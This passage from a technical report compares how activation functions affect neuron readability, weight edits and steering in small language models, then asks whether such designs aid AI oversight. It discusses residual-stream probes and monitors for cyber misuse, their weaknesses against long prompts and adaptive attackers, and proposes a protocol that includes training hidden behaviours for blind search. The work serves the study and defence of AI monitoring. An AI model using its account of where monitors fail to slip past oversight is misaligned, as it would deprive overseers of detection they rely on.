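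So sigmoid made it easier to find the tokens that drive a neuron without making those tokens' embeddings more similar. Embedding similarity misses some real categories, such as auxiliary verbs. Still, someone looking for neurons that each represent one clear concept can't assume that a sigmoid model has more of them.

### How many components a prediction uses

Oskin also counted the components behind each prediction to which a model gave a probability of at least 30%. A component is either a neuron or an attention channel, which is one of the 768 values that a layer's attention heads collect. Each model except the set-operator one has 46,080 components.

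Each component adds to or subtracts from the predicted token's logit. To find the direct contributors, Oskin ranked components by contribution and counted how many were needed to reach 90% of the net total. For example, if the contributions are 5, 3, −2 and −1, the net total is 5 and the first component is enough. The absolute values add up to 11, so reaching 90% of that total would take three components. In the GELU model, the median count was 53 using the net total and 23,971 using absolute values, because most contributions cancel.

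He then traced each contributing neuron back to the components that supplied 90% of its net input, and repeated this until no new components appeared. He included attention channels but did not trace back through them. Removing all the components he found changed 93 to 100% of predictions, depending on the model, while removing the same number of randomly chosen components changed at most 9%.

| Activation function | Direct contributors | Traced all the way back | Fewest removed to change the prediction | Enough to reproduce it |
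|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 53 | 736 | 13 | 8 |
| Sigmoid | 34 | 99 | 4 | 12 |
| Softplus | 36 | 123 | 5 | 10 |
| ReLU | 32 | 182 | 5 | 13 |
| Set operators | 36 | 120 | 5 | 21 |

The full trace was four to seven times larger in the GELU model than in the others, so someone explaining one of its predictions would have to check far more components. Oskin also removed direct contributors in order of size to see how many removals it took to change a prediction. The GELU model needed more than the others, with a median of 13. That median excludes the 27% of its predictions that no number of removals changed.

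The last column shows the opposite pattern. For this test, Oskin searched for a small set of components that could produce the same token when he set all the others at that position to zero. The GELU model needed the fewest components. A different search replaced the output of the excluded components with an estimate from a fixed linear function of each layer's input, and it found sets of 18 components for GELU and 4 for sigmoid. The order of the models therefore depends on the method, and neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest set.

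Another weakness of the traces is that the number of components supplying 90% of a neuron's net input is undefined when that input is zero or negative. About a third of the traced components in the GELU model and more than half in the sigmoid model had zero or negative net input. If traces stop at such components, that would partly explain the sigmoid model's smaller total.

### Strengthening a neuron's effect on a token

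The simplest edit Oskin compared adds a multiple of a chosen token's embedding to a neuron's write column, so that the neuron promotes that token. He measured how much the token's logit rose where the neuron was active. He also measured the side effect, which is how much the next-token probabilities changed where the neuron was inactive. The table shows both results for four of the models, with side effects in nats (lower is better).

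| Activation function | Highest rise in the token's logit | Side effects at a rise of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 3.3–3.9 | 0.023–0.085 |
| Sigmoid | 6.3–8.4 | 0.006–0.041 |
| Softplus | 8.7–9.3 | 0.003–0.006 |
| Set operators | 10.1–14.3 | 0.003–0.005 |

The edit had at least 1.6 times as much effect in the other models as in the GELU model, usually with fewer side effects, though one sigmoid run had more side effects than one GELU run. In the GELU model, the effect peaked at the second of four edit strengths and then declined, while the side effects kept growing. Oskin suggests that the edit competes with other jobs that a GELU neuron does, but the experiment did not test this directly. It covered only two or three runs of each model, with 34 to 40 neurons in each.

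### Installing a new association

Installing a new association, such as "after token A, predict token B", worked much better in the GELU model. To install one, Oskin took the least active neuron in a layer and set its read row to the layer's average vector for A minus the mean over all the candidate tokens. He then set its write column to the output direction for B. In the GELU model, this moved B from rank 578 to rank 1 where A occurred. Elsewhere B's rank barely changed, from 778 to 782, and the loss on unseen text rose only from 3.173 to 3.181.

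An installation counted as successful if it moved B into the top ten predictions after A, did not make B more likely elsewhere, and raised the loss by less than 10%. In one set of trials, 32% of installations succeeded in the GELU model and none succeeded in the other four models.

Sigmoid fails because it doesn't output 0 when the new neuron's pre-activation is 0. Suppose the pre-activation is 4 on A and 0 on every other token. GELU outputs 4.00 and 0, but sigmoid outputs 0.98 and 0.5. The sigmoid neuron therefore adds about half as much of B's direction at every other token as it does at A. A larger write column increases both amounts, so B becomes more likely everywhere.

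ReLU can output exactly zero, and the ReLU neuron's output on A was about 40 times its output on other tokens. But its output on A was only about a ninth of the GELU neuron's, so it needed a much larger write column to have the same effect. The ReLU model's residual stream was also smaller in magnitude, and an edit of the same strength raised its loss four times as much as it raised the GELU model's.

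Redirecting an existing neuron was difficult for similar reasons. Oskin kept the neuron's write column and changed only its read row, so that a different token would activate it. His measure of how far the neuron's usual effect moved to the new token was 2.94 for GELU, 0.36 for softplus, 0.05 for ReLU and 0.002 for sigmoid. A sigmoid neuron can add at most one copy of its write column, however strongly the new token activates it.

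### Two ways to repair the edit

One repair, called the correction, cancels the unwanted constant output. In the sigmoid example, subtracting 0.5 copies of B's direction at every token leaves 0.48 copies on A and none on other tokens. The models have no biases to store the correction, so Oskin spread it over the write columns of other neurons whose output hardly varies. Spreading it over every neuron in the layer worked worse, because together the neurons could reproduce the new association and cancel it as well.

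The other repair, the threshold, lowers the new neuron's pre-activation by nearly the same amount at every token. Oskin did this by changing the read row along a direction that is almost constant in the layer's input. The table shows how often installation succeeded for 23 token pairs at five depths and five strengths.

| Activation function | No repair | Correction | Threshold | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
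| GELU | 25% | 32% | 75% | 67% |
| Sigmoid | 1% | 6% | 4% | 33% |
| Softplus | 0% | 9% | 1% | 27% |
| ReLU | 1% | 16% | 8% | 36% |
| Set operators | 0% | 5% | 6% | 33% |

Away from A, the threshold reduced the sigmoid neuron's average output from 0.42 to 0.004. Even this positive output made B slightly more likely everywhere, which counted as a failure. In the GELU model, the average output became slightly negative, which made B less likely elsewhere but did not count as a failure. The correction removed this negative output, so GELU did worse with both repairs than with the threshold alone. A test that also penalized making B less likely elsewhere would probably reduce GELU's lead.

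Part of the difficulty comes from the lack of biases. With biases, an editor could set the threshold in the neuron's input bias and store the correction in the layer's output bias. Llama and Gemma also lack these biases, so the problem isn't limited to these small models.

It was still hard to give attention channels new associations after the correction. In the GELU model, an edited channel's value was 0.44 higher where A occurred than elsewhere, compared with 0.04 in the sigmoid model. Oskin attributes this to the limit on attention values, not to the feed-forward activation function.

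### Adding a vector to the residual stream

The activation function had little effect on how well the direction of a vector added to the residual stream was preserved. Oskin added vectors at 10% of positions, each a tenth as long as the typical stream vector at that layer, and measured the cosine between the added vector and the change it caused just before the output. In the GELU model, the cosine was 0.11 for vectors added before layer 2 (counting from zero) and between 0.33 and 0.81 for different kinds of vectors added before the last layer. The sigmoid model's cosines were similar, at 0.10 before layer 2 and 0.39 before the last layer.

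Oskin also steered both models through one existing neuron at a time, by multiplying the neuron's read row by the normalization layer's gains, subtracting the mean, and adding the result to the stream two layers earlier. In one GELU example, this moved the neuron's token, "around", from rank 1,116 to rank 32 and raised the loss by 0.049 nats. Across twelve neurons per model, the chosen neuron accounted for 86% of the effect with GELU and 88% with sigmoid. Dividing by the gains instead of multiplying gave a vector that suppressed the neuron.

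### How much the activation function explains

The evidence is strongest for GELU's reversed order, because Oskin showed it within a single trained model, where differences in attention could not affect the result. The smaller traces and stronger promotion edits are less certain because the compared models also had different attention layers. Changing the attention layers itself lowered agreement for attention channels, which at 8 tokens was 84% in the GELU model, 65% in the sigmoid model and 52% in the ReLU model.

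Among public models, Oskin's traces reached 700 components in OPT-125M, which uses ReLU and ordinary attention, and 984 in GPT-2, which uses GELU. The gap is much smaller than the one between 182 and 736 in his own models. OPT and GPT-2 also differ in their training, so this comparison isn't enough to tell whether attention explains the rest. Across twelve public models, the number of sources behind each neuron was not clearly related to the activation function.

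All the controlled results come from one researcher, one dataset and one small model size. The readability test favors monotone functions because it measures whether the order of pre-activations predicts the order of outputs. It covers only common single tokens, and none of the experiments involved training a probe for deception or harmful intent. A probe that reads the residual stream can work even if individual neurons don't preserve the order of their inputs, so it might gain nothing from sigmoid or softplus.

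The models also have plain feed-forward layers, whereas most current language models have gated ones. In a gated layer, a monotone gate function would not guarantee that a token with a higher gate value gets a higher output. Suppose two tokens have gate values of 1 and 2 and linear values of 3 and 1. With a sigmoid gate, their outputs are 2.19 and 0.88, which reverses the order. The linear value can also make the output negative, as it did for nearly half of the components in Oskin's sign test on gated models. Predicting a gated neuron's drivers would require both of its read rows, whichever function the gate uses.

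## Testing whether a design makes a model easier to oversee

Oskin's sigmoid neurons were easier to interpret from their weights than GELU neurons, but it was harder to add new associations to them. Whether such a design makes a model easier to oversee depends on what the overseer needs to do.

### Four different claims

| Claim | How to test it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons are readable | Predict which new texts will activate a neuron | Whether any monitor benefits |
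| The weights are readable | Predict a layer's output without running text through it | How often the relevant inputs occur in use |
| Monitors are more accurate | Count missed cases at a fixed rate of false alarms | Why the monitor works |
| Steering works better | Measure the intended change and the side effects | Whether anyone can explain the change |

Success on one of these tests is weak evidence of success on the others. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then predict which texts would activate it. Their steering score combined how strongly the target concept appeared in the text, how fluent the text was, and how well it followed instructions.

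The rank correlation between the autoencoders' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30. The more interpretable autoencoder in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared when Wang and colleagues kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Those features were the best for steering.

A claim about control should name the operation tested, because activation functions can rank differently on different operations. When Oskin amplified existing neurons, their own named tokens moved more than other neurons' tokens in 99% of trials with softplus, 94% with GELU and 82% with ReLU. When Oskin installed new associations, GELU did far better than the other two.

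### Why cleaner neurons may not help a monitor

Most monitors apply a trained probe to the residual stream rather than to individual neurons. The stream contains the sum of the vectors that all the neurons add to it. Suppose one neuron adds a vector d in one model, while in another model a hundred neurons each add 0.01 × d, along with other vectors that cancel out. A probe's score would change by the same amount in both models, although only the first has a single neuron that someone could label.

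Published accounts of probes built for real use support this objection. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind probes that Google DeepMind deployed to detect cyberattack requests. The probes read the residual stream at one layer near the middle of the model. The paper's preferred probe passes each token's vector through a small neural network, takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as its score.

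Taking the maximum window score matters for long prompts. If ten consecutive tokens score 5 and the other 9,990 score 0, the mean over the whole prompt is 0.005, but the highest-scoring window still scores 5. More varied training data and passing uncertain cases to a language model also improved results. Passing on 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. None of these improvements required changing Gemini's architecture.

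*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that reads activations while the model generates text. Instead of the usual linear probe, it uses a small recurrent network, which carries information from one token to the next and is trained on long records of AI agents at work. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software for running probes on live traffic. Some of its probes can stop the model mid-response, but users have to supply trained probes themselves.

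The objection's main weakness is that a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and there is little reason to expect one trained on cyberattacks to detect deception. Even a probe trained on the right behaviour can miss it in unfamiliar settings. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and their methods did little to stop attackers who adapted to the monitor.

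Readable neurons or weights might reveal a problem that nobody thought to label. For example, weight comparisons detected a backdoor in a small bilinear image classifier without knowledge of its trigger. But developers can also look for unlabelled features in an ordinary model by training a sparse autoencoder on it, so a new architecture has to improve on that method, not just on the ordinary model's raw neurons. The case for cleaner neurons seems weak for a known hazard with plenty of labelled examples, and rests mainly on hazards without labels.

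### The comparison that seems to be missing

The activation function could still affect a residual-stream probe indirectly, by changing what the model learns. In the small networks that Alleman and colleagues trained, those with ReLU retained more task-irrelevant information than those with Tanh. Only an experiment can show whether a similar difference affects safety monitors in language models.

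A brief literature search found no comparison of monitor accuracy across language models that differ only in activation function or normalization, although one may exist. The available comparisons use models that differ in many other ways. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* trained linear probes for sentiment on three public models:

| Model | Accuracy on the prompt | Accuracy on the twentieth generated token |
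|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.2% | 77.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 85.5% | 77.1% |

Llama ranks first when probes read the prompt and last when they read the twentieth token. Scores also depend much more on the layer than on the model. On the prompt, probes averaged 75.1% at an early layer and about 90% at the middle and later layers tested. Gemma has a GELU gate and extra normalization, but it is also half the size of the others and had different training, so these scores can't isolate the effect of either design choice.

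Aparin and Gaintseva's rescaling test avoided differences between models, but it does not show what a model trained with different normalization would have learned.

Researchers could begin to fill this gap without training a language model. With *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) released four 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, one each with SwiGLU, ReLU, squared ReLU and ReGLU (ReLU in the gate). Running the same probes on all four would give a first estimate of the activation function's effect, though with one model per function, a small difference could still be due to chance variation between training runs. Baroni and colleagues' GPT-2 models with and without LayerNorm could be used in the same way to estimate the effect of normalization.

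### Bad models can look readable

All three GELU runs that Oskin excluded for poor perplexity scored as more readable than the five successful ones. The overlap in the table is the share of a neuron's eight main driving tokens that are correctly predicted from its weights. Tokens are ranked by average rank, and the overlap is not corrected for chance.

| GELU run | Perplexity | Overlap | Independent directions |
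|---|---|---|---|
| Five successful runs | 19.0–19.7 | 34–38% | 98–107 |
| First failed run | 21.6 | 49% | 46 |
| Second failed run | 24.4 | 41% | 41 |
| Third failed run | 39.5 | 49% | 30 |

The last column explains the high scores. It estimates how many independent directions the model uses to represent different tokens, averaged over the first five layers. The estimate, called the participation ratio, uses the variances λᵢ along the principal axes of the token vectors:

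(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The participation ratio is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 169/103, or about 1.6, because one direction dominates. In two of the failed runs, the ratio at a single layer fell to about 2 and about 1, respectively, out of a maximum of 768. The weights of such a model are easier to interpret because its representations have lost most of their variety.

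Including one failed GELU run would have shrunk the reported readability gap between GELU and the more readable designs by about a third. Checking for collapsed representations can miss failed runs. One failed sigmoid run had a healthy participation ratio but scored as more readable than every successful sigmoid run, and Oskin could not explain why. He therefore excluded runs based on perplexity alone, before looking at their readability.

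A model can also train stably and be readable partly because it represents less. Oskin's ReLU model was the most readable by this measure but less accurate than the others. By his count, its neurons responded to at most about half as many tokens as the sigmoid model's.

The scoring method can also mislead. In one test, Oskin described components using the tokens associated with their inputs, then checked whether each description contained a token that activated the component. For components that didn't directly name the predicted token, the descriptions succeeded 63% of the time with softplus and 50% with GELU. But descriptions assembled from elsewhere in the same model succeeded 37% of the time with softplus and 17% with GELU. Softplus had the higher raw score mostly because the same few labels recurred often.

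Excluding neurons that no token clearly drives, which is meant to reduce noise, raised the GELU model's score by about six points. The exclusion raises scores more for models with more of these neurons, so it can change the result of a comparison.

### Two ReLU models with opposite results

Oskin also counted token-selective neurons, whose responses are concentrated on fewer tokens than those of 95% of random directions in the same layer. About 5% of neurons would meet this criterion by chance.

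| Model | Activation function | Attention values | Token-selective neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's softplus model | Softplus | Limited to 0–1 | 70% |
| Oskin's sigmoid model | Sigmoid | Limited to 0–1 | 65% |
| Oskin's ReLU model | ReLU | Limited to 0–1 | 64% |
| Oskin's GELU model | GELU | Ordinary | 38% |
| GPT-2 (124M) | GELU | Ordinary | 22% |
| OPT-125M | ReLU | Ordinary | 11% |

OPT, an older public model from Meta that uses ReLU, had the lowest share of selective neurons among the twelve public models tested. Comparing it with GPT-2 would suggest that ReLU halves this share, but comparing Oskin's own models would suggest that ReLU raises it from 38% to 64%. OPT and GPT-2 also differ in their training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of ReLU.

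Oskin's comparison is much closer to a controlled one, except that he also changed attention. All his models with limited attention values score between 64% and 70%, whichever feed-forward function they use, so limiting those values could account for much of the GELU model's lower score.

By another measure, contributions cancel less in both ReLU models than in the two GELU models. In Oskin's ReLU model, reaching 90% of a prediction's total takes 98 times as many components when counting absolute contributions as when counting net contributions. The ratio is 106 in OPT, 452 in his GELU model and 264 in GPT-2. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could use OPT to support either conclusion about ReLU. The earlier difference in steering between a Llama and a Gemma model is equally hard to attribute to their activation functions, SiLU and GELU.

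### What a different activation function costs

In older comparisons of models with about 1.3 billion parameters, most of the common activation functions performed similarly. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, measured an average accuracy of 42.79% with GELU and 42.95% with SwiGLU on 27 tasks, where random guessing would score 33.3%. On a different set of eight tasks, Zhang and colleagues measured 50.53% with SwiGLU, 50.48% with squared ReLU, 50.36% with ReGLU and 48.85% with plain ReLU. Both comparisons relied on single training runs, so only plain ReLU's disadvantage is large enough to take seriously.

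SwiGLU and squared ReLU may not stay nearly tied at larger scales, since *Training nGPT* found a 1% gap in training loss with models of up to 30 billion parameters. The largest models were trained on most of their text at least twice, which distorted their loss on new text, so the gap may not be exactly 1% in other training runs.

Changing only the function inside a gate appears to hurt performance less. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) tested three functions in a gated layer that uses masks to reduce the number of trained weights. GELU had the highest average accuracy without examples in the prompt, SiLU had the lowest perplexity, and ReLU was slightly weaker than both. However, a neuron's output can be negative even with ReLU in the gate.

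Converting a trained model can be more expensive than choosing the function at the start. Zhang and colleagues replaced SwiGLU with ReGLU in Llama 2 and continued training for about 5 billion tokens:

| Llama 2 size | Average with SwiGLU | Average after conversion to ReGLU |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 54.7% | 51.7% |
| 13B | 57.9% | 56.1% |
| 70B | 69.6% | 63.5% |

The researchers suspect that the largest model needed more training. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 54% to 36%, a much bigger loss than the drop in its average. A developer should therefore set limits on losses in individual abilities as well as in the average.

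Adding normalization can also reduce performance. Le Scao and colleagues found that adding a LayerNorm directly after the token embeddings lowered average accuracy from 43.46% to 42.24%. But extra RMSNorm after each layer slightly improved perplexity in the 7-billion-parameter comparison described earlier, so the effect depends on where the extra normalization goes.

### Predicting how well steering will work

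Testing many steering vectors in many models takes a lot of computing. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a cheap measure that helps predict which vectors will work. They compute a difference-in-means steering vector μ from two groups of activations, one for answers that show a behaviour and one for answers that don't. Its signal-to-noise ratio is

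‖μ‖² / (total variance of the first group + total variance of the second)

If μ has length 6 and the groups have total variances of 40 and 50, the ratio is 6²/(40 + 50) = 0.4. If the variances were 10 and 14, the ratio would be 6²/(10 + 14) = 1.5, and steering would probably work better.

Across 38 multiple-choice datasets and six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability and accounted for about 58% of its variation. Steerability was the slope of the line relating steering strength to the model's preference for the target answer. Controlling for either the dataset or the layer lowered the correlation only to 0.74. In artificial data with a known feature direction, a high ratio usually meant that μ pointed close to that direction.

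This evidence is correlational and covers only one way of computing steering vectors. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not check whether steering made the model's writing worse, and their models were not matched in design. The ratio may therefore predict which behaviours are easy to steer without predicting which architecture is easier to steer.

The ratio is convenient for comparing architectures because doubling every activation leaves it unchanged, so a model doesn't score higher just because its residual stream vectors are larger. But a single high-variance coordinate can dominate the total variance. A coordinate with a variance of 10,000 contributes more than 4,000 others combined if each has a variance of 1. When designs differ in normalization, it makes sense to calculate the ratio both with and without outlier coordinates.

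### A test protocol

1. Write down the claim and the capability budget before training. For example, a developer might predict that a new design will miss 5 percentage points fewer attacks than SwiGLU when both raise false alarms on 1% of harmless requests. The budget might allow a 1% higher loss and no more than a two-point drop on any major benchmark.

2. Train matched models that differ in one component. Keep the data, training schedule and parameter count the same. Zhang and colleagues did this by giving plain layers 8,192 neurons and gated layers 5,376, since each gated neuron has more weights. If the new design also changes attention, train all four combinations of old and new parts.

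3. Train at least five seeds of each design. Set a perplexity limit for failed runs in advance, and publish the results of every run, including those above the limit. Save earlier checkpoints of the standard model as well. If the new design has a higher loss, compare it with a standard checkpoint that has the same loss, because a weaker model can look more readable.

4. Check for collapsed representations. Calculate the participation ratio at every layer, since an average can hide a collapse in one of them. Random noise can make the ratio too high. To correct for this, Oskin estimated the token vectors from two separate sets of passages and used only the variation that the sets shared.

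5. Train the same kinds of probe on every model, with the same labelled examples. Choose the layer separately for each model, using validation data, because the best layer may differ. Repeat the probe training with several seeds too, since Kramár and colleagues found large differences between seeds, especially for nonlinear probes.

6. Test the probes on held-out examples and on kinds of data missing from training. The Gemini tests included long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks generated by automated red-teaming, none of which the probes had trained on. Choose alarm thresholds on separate validation data. It is also worth repeating the test with 20, 200 and 2,000 labelled examples, because a design that needs fewer labels would be useful even if accuracy eventually evens out.

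7. Test what readable components add beyond probes. One team can train a hidden behaviour into both designs, and a second team can search for it without labelled examples. The second team should have the same amount of time for each model and be free to use sparse autoencoders on both.

8. Draw steering curves. Follow the earlier procedure for sweeping strengths and measuring side effects, with a new vector for each model, and record each vector's signal-to-noise ratio. Then compare side effects at the same size of intended effect, as Oskin did for his edits, because the same strength can do very different amounts in two models. Report the largest effect each model reaches within the capability budget.

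9. Treat each trained model as one observation. Ten thousand test prompts give a precise score for one model, but they don't show how much the score would change if someone trained that model again. If five SwiGLU models miss between 10% and 16% of attacks and five models with the new design miss between 9% and 15%, the new design has not shown a clear advantage.

10. Repeat the main comparisons at a larger size before adopting the design. SwiGLU's advantage over squared ReLU grew with scale, and any benefit for monitoring could grow or shrink too.
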